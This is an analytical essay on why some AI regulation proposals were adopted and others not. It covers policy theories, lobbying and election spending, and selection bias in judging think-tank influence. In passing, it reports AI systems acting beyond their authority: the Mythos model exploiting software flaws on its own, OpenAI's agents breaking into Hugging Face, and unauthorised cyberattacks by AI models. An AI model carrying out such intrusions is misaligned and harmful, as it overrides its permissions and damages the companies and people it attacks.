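ChatGPT drew attention to AI. The Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* describes Congress and the White House scrambling to produce guidelines in 2023. At the May hearing where Sam Altman asked for a licensing agency, Senator Hawley compared AI to the atomic bomb, according to the Brennan Center. In Kingdon's terms, the problem reached the agenda before the solution was ready, since the main white paper on licensing came out two months after the hearing.

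The problem was also still mostly a forecast. Leicht argued that advocates were trying to regulate abilities that did not yet exist, so companies would bear the costs immediately while the public might see no benefit for years. Warnings about AI and biological weapons left some policymakers more alarmed than the evidence justified. When later studies suggested the current danger was limited, the advocates lost credibility.

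| | After ChatGPT, 2023 | After Mythos and the Hugging Face breach, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Experts predicted serious harm, but little had happened yet | Mythos could exploit software flaws on its own, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company |
| Solution | Licensing plans without agreed standards or tests | Federal drafts, state laws to copy and a federal centre that already tested models |
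| Politics | A president willing to act and a divided Congress | A president opposed to mandatory rules and a Republican Congress facing an election |
| Federal result by early December | A reporting duty, 11 months after ChatGPT's release | Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal within three months of Mythos, then several bills |

Neither episode had led to a federal licensing law by the end of the period the table covers. The shocks of 2026 changed more in the executive branch, where officials could act without a vote, than in Congress, where they led to more detailed bills.

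It is also difficult to credit the intrusion into Hugging Face with the government's strongest action, because Trump's June 2026 order and the export controls on Anthropic both came before it. The intrusion best fits the political scientist Thomas Birkland's narrow definition of a focusing event, which is something sudden, uncommon, usually harmful and confined to a particular place. ChatGPT's release barely qualifies, and Mythos fits only in part, since Anthropic announced a danger before it had harmed anyone.

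The intrusion's effect on Congress is uncertain too. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had published a draft before it happened. Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and planned a subcommittee investigation. But people close to the main Senate talks attributed that bill largely to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who said the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction. His warning was much like those experts gave in 2023. The intrusion may have made senators more willing to believe Coxon, but nobody can separate the two effects.

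Officials probably responded faster this time mainly because Mythos gave them a particular product to restrict and a specific reason to restrict it. In 2023 they faced a general worry about future models, and GPT-4 was already on sale. The work of the intervening years also helped. Leicht thought the new safety institutes were the main success of the first window, because they built expertise without provoking much opposition. When the White House wanted models tested in 2026, the American institute, by then renamed, had already been testing them for two years.

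Kingdon's theory would have led most people to expect neither Congress nor the White House to act, because the president opposed regulation and so one of the theory's three conditions was missing. That prediction was right about Congress but wrong about the White House. A defender could answer that national-security officials wanted action and were also part of the political stream. That may well be true, but sympathetic officials are easy to find after they have won, so finding them doesn't show that the theory could have predicted the outcome.

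Sabatier's framework correctly predicted that a government hostile to regulation would not adopt mandatory rules. The June order disclaimed licensing, and the September accord relied on promises by companies. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, relays a report that Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions on the accord and circulated language that ended up in it. The framework would not have predicted that the same administration would force Anthropic's models off the market. It also has difficulty explaining Mythos, because that shock came from an AI company rather than from outside AI policy. Later versions of the framework allow for internal shocks, which makes them more realistic but harder to disprove.

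Baumgartner and Jones would have expected another burst at some point, but their theory could not have predicted that it would come in 2026 or start in the executive branch.

### Windows declared in advance

The usual criticism of "policy windows" is that people identify them after the event. They can say the window was open if a proposal passed, and closed or too small if it failed, which is how Leicht described the period after ChatGPT. Because the concept fits either outcome, it does not explain why one happened instead of the other.

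Supporters of the theories answer, as Kingdon did, that some windows open on a schedule, with elections, budgets and the expiry of old laws. They also argue that a theory can describe a pattern correctly without giving dates, as seismologists can explain earthquakes they cannot forecast. This second defence requires researchers to measure the pattern, as Baumgartner and Jones's followers have done with government budgets. Most yearly budget changes are tiny and a few are enormous, with fewer moderate changes than a bell curve would produce. *Complex Politics* (2015) therefore seems too harsh in describing the evidence for such theories as mainly qualitative.

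Even with good data, researchers can count too many events as outside shocks. *Exploring the Political Agenda of the European Parliament* (2016) used software to track how much attention members paid to different topics. Attention to fisheries stayed fairly steady for ten years, then rose in 2010, when the European Commission presented the results of a consultation on reforming fisheries policy. The study treats this as support for punctuated equilibrium. But consultations are a routine part of law-making, and if routine business counts as an outside shock, researchers will find one to explain almost any rise in attention.

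AI policy has too short a history for that kind of measurement. Perry and Uuk urged researchers in 2019 to study timing and political feasibility, but according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026), they offered no way to measure either. For now, forecasts that people wrote before they knew the result are a better test.

In August 2025, a month after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, Kauffman reported in *Congress urged to act as AI policy crossroads nears* that policy veterans saw a rare and temporary alignment between both parties and the industry. One said the "stars are aligning". More than a year later, Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law.

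Leicht did better in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026). Early in the year, he predicted deadlock in Congress until the November elections, because Democrats could expect better terms afterwards and wanted to campaign on the issue in the meantime. He was right about Congress, but he also expected little else to happen in AI policy before the elections, and the June order and export controls proved him wrong. Kingdon's theory would have produced a similar mistake. Both forecasts focused on who controlled Congress and could not account for a model that nobody outside Anthropic had seen.

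In 2024 Leicht suggested that safety advocates might have done better to wait until the risks were more tangible, though he admitted that this argument would be less persuasive if danger arrived in sudden jumps. The tangible risks from Mythos did bring faster action in 2026. But officials and legislators drew on thresholds, tests and draft laws from earlier years, so advocates who had waited would have had much less to offer.

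### The elections of November 2026

On 3 November, Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. In Kingdon's theory, this change in the political stream opens a policy window when the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Its effect on AI policy is not yet known.

The 2026 midterm results do not show that voters wanted rules for frontier models. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, but people can oppose a data centre because of their electricity bills. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's campaign groups lost, but many of them might have lost anyway because the election went badly for Republicans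 generally. Leicht had warned in his forecast that wider political trends would make the results hard to interpret.

Democratic leaders have promised to move quickly. In September, House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called on lawmakers to "act urgently", according to ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) shows that their priorities vary. Chuck Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, named energy costs as one of his. Lori Trahan planned bills on independent evaluation of leading models and on companies' responsibility for harm. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, had campaigned for an independent AI regulator.

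In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating the best approach when one senator proposed a special committee on AI, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). House Democrats had discussed a similar committee, with power to compel testimony, but expected resistance from members of the committees that already oversee AI. Baumgartner and Jones would regard such a committee as important even if it passed nothing, because it would give critics of the industry an institution of their own. By 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) had linked the party's plans to recent unauthorised cyberattacks by AI models.

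Trump can veto any bill. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. They could also attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass every year. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) wrote that the threat of a veto could push Congress towards lighter regulation. Leicht had expected Trump to sign a bipartisan law, because a veto would embarrass Vice President Vance as a presidential candidate. He also expected the chance to pass such a law to end around late 2027, when presidential candidates would start to campaign on AI and have less reason to compromise.

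This time the theories can be compared before the result is known. Kingdon's implies that Trahan's testing bill is more likely to pass than a proposal for a new regulator, because Congress already has detailed drafts on testing, but that neither has much chance unless Trump changes his mind or his party abandons him. Sabatier's implies that federal policy will stay basically voluntary while Trump can veto bills, unless there is another shock. If Trump signed a compulsory testing law in 2027 without such a shock, Sabatier's framework would have failed a fair test. Baumgartner and Jones's theory makes no comparable prediction, but it suggests that sudden change is more likely than gradual change.

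## What separated the unadopted proposals from the adopted ones

Lori Trahan's testing bill would cost developers less than a new regulator with licensing powers, and a tester, unlike that regulator, can't block a model's release. Five pairs of proposals help show how much such differences matter. Both proposals in each pair address the same subject, but governments adopted only one.

### The five adopted measures

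Britain and the United States did not adopt licensing, but each announced a testing institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Neither government needed a new statute, because each put its institute inside an existing department and developers agreed to the tests voluntarily.

Governments have required developers to report training compute but have never capped it. The American reporting requirement rested on the Defense Production Act and lasted from October 2023 to January 2025. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10²⁵ operations.

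Incident reporting and strict liability apply after something goes wrong. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, require developers to report serious safety incidents to the state.

Published safety frameworks were adopted, but binding pauses were not. Leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and California's SB 53 later required large developers to do so. New York and Illinois passed similar laws.

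The last pair is the UN's scientific panel and an inspectorate. The General Assembly created the panel by resolution in August 2025, so no country had to ratify a treaty.

### Scoring the pairs

Six features might explain why governments adopted one proposal in each pair and not the other:

- Cost to developers is high if the measure could delay a model or put much of a company's money at risk. It is medium if the company would only have to open its premises and records.
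- Rivals must agree if the measure works only when competing companies or governments accept it together.
- Existing authority means that an official body could act without a new statute or treaty.
- Prior practice means that companies or governments were already doing something similar voluntarily.
- A measure is easy to undo if its creator can cancel it without repealing a statute or leaving a treaty.
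- Power to say no means that somebody could use the measure to stop a model's training or release.

The adopted measure comes first in each pair. "Binding pause" here means a legal duty on all the leading developers.

| Proposal | Cost to developers | Rivals must agree | Existing authority | Prior practice | Easy to undo | Power to say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing institutes | Low | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
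| Licensing | High | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Compute reporting | Low | No | Yes | No | Yes in the US, no in the EU | No |
| Compute cap | High | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Incident reporting | Low | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Strict liability | High | No | Yes, through the courts | No | No | No |
| Published frameworks | Low | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Binding pause | High | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
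| Scientific panel | None | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inspectorate | Medium | Yes | No | No | No | In some versions |
| Pairs in which the adopted measure had the advantage | 5 | 3 | 3, with 1 the other way | 3, one of them weakly | 3 | 3 or 4 |

The burden on developers is the only factor that separates the adopted proposal from the unadopted one in all five pairs. A developer can comply with any of the adopted measures by having staff write reports or help testers, without delaying its models. The inspectorate is the least certain example of this pattern, since an agency that only counted chips might burden companies very little.

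None of the adopted measures gives anyone the power to stop a model. Strict liability wouldn't either, but no legislature has adopted it for AI catastrophes, so leaving out that power doesn't guarantee adoption.

The need for agreement between rivals is a serious obstacle to a compute cap, a binding pause and an inspectorate. It can't explain why licensing and strict liability weren't adopted, because a single country could introduce either one. A government might worry that either one would make its country fall behind foreign competitors, but that is a worry about cost.

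Existing legal authority mostly affected how quickly proposals were adopted. The American reporting duty and the two testing institutes appeared within days of each other in 2023, while the state laws on incidents and frameworks took until 2025. Strict liability is the exception, because American judges have always been able to extend the rule for abnormally dangerous activities to AI without legislation but have not done so.

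Companies' existing practices helped proposals get adopted when the companies wanted to continue those practices, as Anthropic did when it supported SB 53. Anthropic also had a policy of pausing, but dropped it before any government made it compulsory.

The adopted proposals may have been reversible more because of how governments carried them out than because governments preferred reversible measures. For example, an official who can create a testing institute without a vote can usually close it the same way.

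### Lobbying and campaign money

Cost may matter so much because AI companies blocked proposals that would have been expensive for them. They had the means to try. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, up 61 per cent on the same months of 2025, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). For the first three months of 2026, Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) put the total for 11 technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations at $20 million.

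Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI $2.22 million, according to Financial Times figures relayed in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Anthropic, the larger spender, was by then asking Congress for stronger rules that would let the government block dangerous models, so these totals don't show what the companies asked for.

The sums spent on elections were much larger. AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The two figures measure different things, and some of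 the money never went into campaigns. For example, Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit on condition that the money not be used on elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

This money also came from two opposing sides. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge put the combined total at $21.3 million.

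Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had helped defeat a well-known author of AI rules without electing an opponent of them. After the primaries, both networks mostly avoided close contests. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. White (2026) found in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* that candidates backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by 4 November. That result is better evidence about crypto spending than about AI spending, because crypto accounted for about $170 million of the total, according to White's later *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026).

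Losing elections doesn't prove that the money had no effect. White argued that much of the crypto groups' influence in Congress came from legislators' fear of them, and AI groups may have hoped to frighten legislators in the same way. Timing is a better objection to the campaign-money explanation. Leading the Future started in August 2025, almost a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and more than two years after developers ignored the call for a six-month pause. Its spending can't explain either decision, though it could have influenced later ones.

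Industry lobbying explains much more about the fate of the state proposals than the international ones. In the states, opposition led to the removal of outside audit requirements from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But OpenAI itself proposed an international inspectorate in 2023, and companies had little need to lobby against a compute treaty that neither Washington nor Beijing supported.

By September 2026, several of the companies were asking for rules that the government refused to make. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that their increasingly urgent warnings had met "political intransigence in Washington". The industry was still divided, with Amodei, Musk and Altman wanting safety measures to catch up while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played down the danger, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle'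 AI as he gathers with tech executives*. When the executives met Trump at the White House, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Trump and Johnson may have listened to Huang and Zuckerberg, or they may have opposed regulation themselves.

### The industry's own defeat

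If industry opposition is enough to defeat a proposal, industry support should greatly improve its chances. The best test is pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. Many technology companies wanted Congress to pre-empt state AI laws. Pre-emption would have cost them nothing and spared them from following fifty sets of rules.

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of Trump's budget bill. Seventeen Republican governors objected in a joint letter. Senators then drafted a narrower five-year version, described in Reason Foundation's *Next steps after the Senate rejected an AI regulation moratorium*. It would have allowed state laws on subjects such as child safety and deceptive practices if they did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, but it would probably still have blocked a new version of SB 1047.

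On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* reports that the vote came after a deal between Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had collapsed. Cruz insisted their compromise would have passed easily. Mike Rounds, a Republican who supported a moratorium, said the final text was "simply not workable". Senators like Rounds voted against this text after it had lost, and many of them would have supported another version.

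Republicans tried again in November to pre-empt state AI laws, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). This time a coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, wanted to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, as Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported.

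The administration then tried to get a similar result without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the attempts:

| Date | Attempt | Result by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | An executive order creates a task force to sue states, and denies some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | No state law struck down |
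| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No statute |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's AI Act | Still a proposal |

These attempts may have had some effect anyway, because a state can back down from an expensive lawsuit even if it might have won. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements.

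Congress itself had not pre-empted state AI laws by the end of November. Industry support was not enough to pass a federal law, even with a sympathetic president and Republican majorities in both chambers. Pre-emption placed no burden on developers, but it would have overridden laws that governors and state legislators had enacted, and those officials had allies in the Senate. The pattern in the five pairs may be a special case of a broader one, in which a proposal struggles when it places a heavy burden on anyone with enough influence to block it.

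### Design faults on both sides

Critics of the unadopted proposals often blame their design, and some of these critics support regulation. Mowshowitz wrote in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that several bills and calls for regulation had set their compute thresholds too low. Afina and Lewis also criticized design when they objected to the nuclear analogy behind an inspectorate.

These objections are reasonable, but the adopted measures have similar faults. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as SB 1047, and its definition of an incident omits many thefts of model weights. The UN's scientific panel also rests on an analogy with the climate panel, although AI changes far faster than the climate.

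Governments tolerate design faults in weak measures because the mistakes do little damage. A reporting threshold set ten times too low makes some developers fill in unnecessary forms, while a compute cap set ten times too low forces them to cancel harmless models. A strong proposal therefore needs a much better design than a weak one before legislators will adopt it.

Better drafting doesn't seem to have been enough to win adoption. SB 1047 was amended in many places at Anthropic's suggestion, and Newsom still vetoed it. MIRI's draft treaty answers many more practical questions than the UN resolution on the scientific panel had to, and no government has endorsed it. Design explains more of the failure of the international red lines, because the main campaign for them left the definitions to others.

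### Did bold demands help the modest ones?

Another explanation is that advocates asked for too much and provoked a backlash. Dario Amodei made this argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that some people worried about AI had called for extreme actions without evidence to justify them, and that treating no action as too extreme "simply leads to backlash". He wanted governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

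Mowshowitz agreed with part of this. He called the 2023 pause letter a mistake and said he had thought so at the time. But he blamed the backlash mainly on a coordinated effort by people with economic interests in AI. He considered most safety advocates extraordinarily restrained, and argued that at some point restraint keeps the warning from being heard. He also pointed out that Anthropic had used the argument for surgical rules to oppose SB 1047, a bill he already considered surgical.

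Other advocates think bold demands help by making smaller ones look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. Herbert Haines described it in the American civil-rights movement, where donations to moderate organisations rose as radical groups became more prominent in the 1960s.

The order of events in AI policy fits the flank effect. The pause letter came out seven months before Biden's reporting requirement and the testing institutes, and Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing a stronger bill. But the order also fits the backlash theory, because nobody knows whether the modest measures would have passed sooner, or in a stronger form, without the more ambitious demands. The industry groups that opposed SB 1047 were not much friendlier to SB 53. Anthropic moved from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to clear support for SB 53, though the later bill required less of it.

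The campaign for pre-emption provides a separate test, because here the industry's side made the bold demand. The demands have become smaller each time:

- In 2025 the House voted for a ten-year moratorium, and senators offered five years with exceptions.
- In June 2026 a draft from Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.
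- In July the two sponsors' FRONTIER Act limited pre-emption to new duties on developers in three areas.
- In November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which stronger state laws would survive and only weaker ones would give way.

The Reason Foundation hoped the failed Senate compromise would lead to a more balanced federal standard, which would be the same flank effect working for the other side of the debate. So far, the evidence suggests a backlash instead. Vermont legislator Monique Priestley told Privacy Daily that the moratorium had brought state legislators from both parties closer together on technology policy. If Congress passes a federal minimum standard in 2027, it will leave the strongest state laws in place, nearly the opposite of what the industry first asked for.

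Bold demands probably help when they draw attention to an ignored problem and hurt when they threaten people who weren't yet involved. The pause letter brought some attention to such a problem. The moratorium created many new opponents by giving legislators in every state a reason to resist.

### Evidence that came late

Most of the alarming evidence about frontier models arrived in 2026, with Mythos and the Hugging Face breach. By then governments had adopted each of the five weaker measures in at least one jurisdiction. Legislators will apparently require reports on a suspected danger, but want more proof before they let an official stop a product.

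Timing alone can't explain why one proposal in a pair was adopted and the other wasn't, however, because both faced the same evidence. The explanation must also include cost or the power to block a proposal. If so, strong proposals should have advanced once the evidence improved, and to some extent they did, in the FRONTIER Act and California's November recommendations.

Congress was much slower. By late September 2026, better evidence had led to stronger drafts but no federal statute. At that time, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the elections.

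### The limits of five pairs

Five pairs are too few for a statistical test. If a feature had no influence on adoption and chance decided which proposal in each pair had the advantage, there would still be a 1 in 32 chance that the feature favoured the adopted proposal in all five pairs. With six independent features, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − (31/32)⁶, or about 17 per cent. The problem is worse than this figure suggests, because the outcomes were known when the pairs were chosen and scored.

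A licence, a compute cap and a binding pause can all stop a model, which also makes them expensive, because a developer that can't release its model loses the sales. No proposal in the table can stop a model cheaply, so the comparison doesn't show whether legislators objected to the power to stop a model or to the expense.

Cases outside the five pairs support different conclusions. Illinois made annual audits compulsory in 2026 even though they cost more than publishing a framework, which suggests that legislators will accept some extra cost if nobody gains the power to block a model. The EU's bans on practices such as social scoring cost frontier developers very little, which suggests that legislators will accept even outright prohibitions if the cost is low.

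The FRONTIER Act's suspension power may provide a better test in 2027, because it would place almost no burden on a developer until the commerce secretary used it to stop a model. If Congress passes the bill with that power intact, the everyday burden of complying with a rule will look like the bigger obstacle to adoption. If members keep the reports and audits but remove the power to suspend, the veto will look like the bigger obstacle.

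## How looking only at successes distorts accounts of think-tank influence

Each of the five pairs includes a proposal that governments did not adopt. Many accounts of think-tank influence leave such proposals out. Their writers start from a law that passed, trace it back to the institute that suggested it, and draw lessons from what the institute did. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that succeeded.

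Political scientists call the same mistake "selecting on the dependent variable". The dependent variable is the outcome a researcher wants to explain, here whether a government adopted a proposal. Barbara Geddes's *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990) shows how this can mislead. Researchers who wanted to know why some developing countries had grown fast often studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico. All five governments kept tight control over workers while their economies were growing fastest, so many researchers concluded that suppressing labour helps growth. They had not checked whether slow-growing countries suppressed it too.

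Geddes scored developing countries from 1, where unions were free and strikes fairly common, to 4, where unions were illegal or the government controlled them completely. She compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982. In East Asia alone, the scores accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in growth. Across the developing world they accounted for only 7 per cent, and the more repressive countries grew slightly more slowly. Geddes did not claim to have disproved the theory, since other differences between countries could hide a real effect.

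### Two hundred invented proposals

Suppose that think tanks make 160 modest proposals about AI and 40 bold ones, and that governments adopt 10 per cent of each, which is 16 modest proposals and 4 bold ones. Modest proposals then make up 80 per cent of the successes only because think tanks made more of them. Anyone who studies only the successes cannot see that the two adoption rates are equal, and may advise think tanks to ask for less.

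Whether modesty helps depends on the failures. The table keeps the same 20 successes and changes how many proposals of each kind failed.

| Modest proposals adopted | Bold proposals adopted | Modest share of successes | Success rate, modest | Success rate, bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 160 | 4 of 40 | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| 16 of 80 | 4 of 120 | 80% | 20% | 3% |
| 16 of 190 | 4 of 10 | 80% | 8% | 40% |

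Suppose 20 of 200 proposals became law, 16 of them modest and 4 bold. If 80 of the 200 were modest and 120 bold, modest proposals were adopted at six times the rate of bold ones. If 190 were modest and 10 bold, bold proposals were adopted at nearly five times the rate of modest ones. The list of 20 laws would look the same in both cases. Modest proposals are more likely to be adopted only if they make up a larger share of the adopted proposals than of all proposals.

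Even if modest proposals were adopted far more often than bold ones, that would not prove that toning down a bold proposal would get it adopted. Modest proposals may deal with easier subjects or come from institutes with better contacts.

Failed proposals matter even to a historian who only wants to explain one law. *Insights and Pitfalls: Selection Bias in Qualitative Research* treats selection bias as relevant even to researchers who don't care whether their findings apply elsewhere. Anyone who says that a meeting with a senator produced a bill is relying on some idea of what such meetings usually produce, and most of them produce nothing. Geddes considered studies of successes ideal for working out in detail how something happened and for suggesting possible causes, but researchers need other cases to test those causes.

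### Four more ways to miscount

A complete list of proposals would still leave room for other mistakes, and each of them can change the result in the invented example.

A think tank may get credit for a measure that would have passed anyway. Suppose 20 of 200 proposals were adopted, but 10 of those would have passed without any think tank's help. The institutes then changed the outcome for 5 per cent of their proposals, not 10 per cent. This is hard to check in real cases. Biden's order used the compute threshold that Jeff Alstott of RAND had suggested to the Senate weeks earlier, but nobody outside the White House can easily know what number officials would have chosen without his testimony.

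Counting a diluted law as a full success also overstates think tanks' influence. For example, someone could list SB 53 as a full victory for the campaign behind SB 1047. If three of the four bold proposals that passed had lost their core requirement by then, the success rate for bold proposals would fall from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, but a list of enacted laws would still show four.

People who remember failures tend to remember the famous ones. Suppose 4 of 40 bold proposals and 16 of 160 modest ones succeed, a rate of 10 per cent for both. A writer knows of all the successes and all 36 bold failures, but only 24 of the 144 modest failures. Modest proposals will seem to succeed 40 per cent of the time and bold ones 10 per cent, so the writer will wrongly conclude that modesty improves a proposal's chances.

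This is a realistic worry because public attention is so uneven. *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons* (Baumgartner and Leech, 2001) used more than 19,000 lobbying reports to study a random sample of 137 issues in Washington. The busiest 5 per cent of the issues accounted for over 45 per cent of the lobbying, and the quietest half for less than 3 per cent. Licensing, the pause letter and an "IAEA for AI" are all famous, as are the unadopted proposals in the five pairs, so the comparison can't show how often cheap, obscure proposals failed.

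The remaining mistake is to end the study period too early. Geddes's example is a study of inflation in Chile by the economist Albert Hirschman. Prices rose by 84 per cent in 1955 but by only 5 per cent in 1960 and 10 per cent in 1961, when the study ended. Hirschman argued that competing groups eventually learn that pushing up prices is futile. Chile had hyperinflation in the 1970s.

Licensing for frontier models shows the same problem in reverse. It appeared to have failed in the United States at the end of 2025, but by the following summer federal officials were deciding when OpenAI could launch a model. Other proposals would have been counted as successes too early. Biden's reporting duty would have qualified in December 2024, a month before Trump ended it, and Anthropic's promise to pause would have qualified in December 2025. Any closing date risks misclassifying some proposals, so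 a fair count has to give its date and use the same waiting period for every proposal.

### What researchers say about measuring influence

Think-tank directors describe their influence differently to scholars and donors, according to the political scientist Donald Abelson in *Think Tanks by the Numbers*. They are cautious with scholars, and one told Abelson that measuring influence was "virtually impossible". To donors they claim enormous influence, citing counts of press mentions, downloads and appearances before legislative committees. Abelson objected that these outputs show how active an institute is but little about what policymakers decided.

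The economist Murray Weidenbaum reached a similar conclusion in a book on think tanks. According to a review by the website On Think Tanks, the book compares claims of influence to a paternity dispute in which men came forward to say they were the father. But there is no equivalent of a DNA test to settle who was responsible for a policy. David Frum, a former fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, said that no indicators of influence are useful.

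Some researchers have measured influence indirectly. Andrew Rich asked congressional staff and journalists to score think tanks on their influence, and ranked the institutes by score. The Center for Global Development, itself a think tank, ranked institutes by how often the media and academics cited them. It described the ranking as a measure of public profile, though it thought a strong profile was probably a good sign of influence. Abelson's research gives some reason to doubt that. According to Western News, he found that some think tanks had played an important role, but that the number of headlines they attracted was often a poor guide to their influence.

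Think tanks also struggle to measure their own influence. For *Whose Bright Idea Was That?* (2023), Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed staff at 16 think tanks around the world, and none claimed to have a system for measuring impact that was useful in all cases. One difficulty was that policies take years to develop and many people contribute to them, so it can be impossible to isolate the effect of a single paper or institute.

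On Think Tanks' *Not influential but useful* (2024) points out that opponents of think tanks spread stories about their power as eagerly as the think tanks do. The Republican letter that overstated RAND's influence on Biden's order is an example. Agreement between a think tank and its critics about its influence is therefore weak evidence.

### Ninety-eight issues with unknown outcomes

Frank Baumgartner, who co-developed punctuated equilibrium theory, helped lead a study that avoids most of these mistakes. In *Collaborative Research on Lobbying* (1999), written before they knew which issues they would study, he and his colleagues described their plan to interview about 100 lobbyists. They published the results in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2008).

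American law requires organisations that lobby the federal government to file reports. Baumgartner and colleagues sampled organisations from these reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They then asked a lobbyist at each organisation to name the last federal issue he or she had worked on, which stopped lobbyists from choosing their favourite victories. The issues ranged from trade with China to payments for social workers in nursing homes.

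Baumgartner and colleagues followed a sample of 98 issues for four years. They identified 2,221 people and organisations with an important role in these issues, and grouped them into 214 "sides" according to the result they wanted. About 40 per cent of these advocates were government officials.

| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
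| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

After four years, policy was still the same on 59 per cent of the issues in the sample. By that standard, it is not surprising that Congress had passed no licensing law three and a half years after Altman asked for one, and the delay needs less explanation than it usually gets. The success rate for think-tank proposals is probably lower still. Every issue in the sample had at least one professional lobbyist working on it, while many think-tank recommendations never have one. Policy on an issue could also change without any particular proposal being adopted.

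Significant changes were twice as common as modest ones. This does not contradict the idea that modest proposals do better, because the categories describe what the government did, and the table does not show how many bold requests it turned down.

The study is also relevant to the AI industry's lobbying. The correlation between a side's resources and its success was only 0.08, where 1 would mean that resources predicted success perfectly. One reason is that rich organisations often opposed each other, as they also did in the 2026 midterms. The number of allies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbying groups made no difference either, which is a reason for caution about rankings by reputation, such as Rich's.

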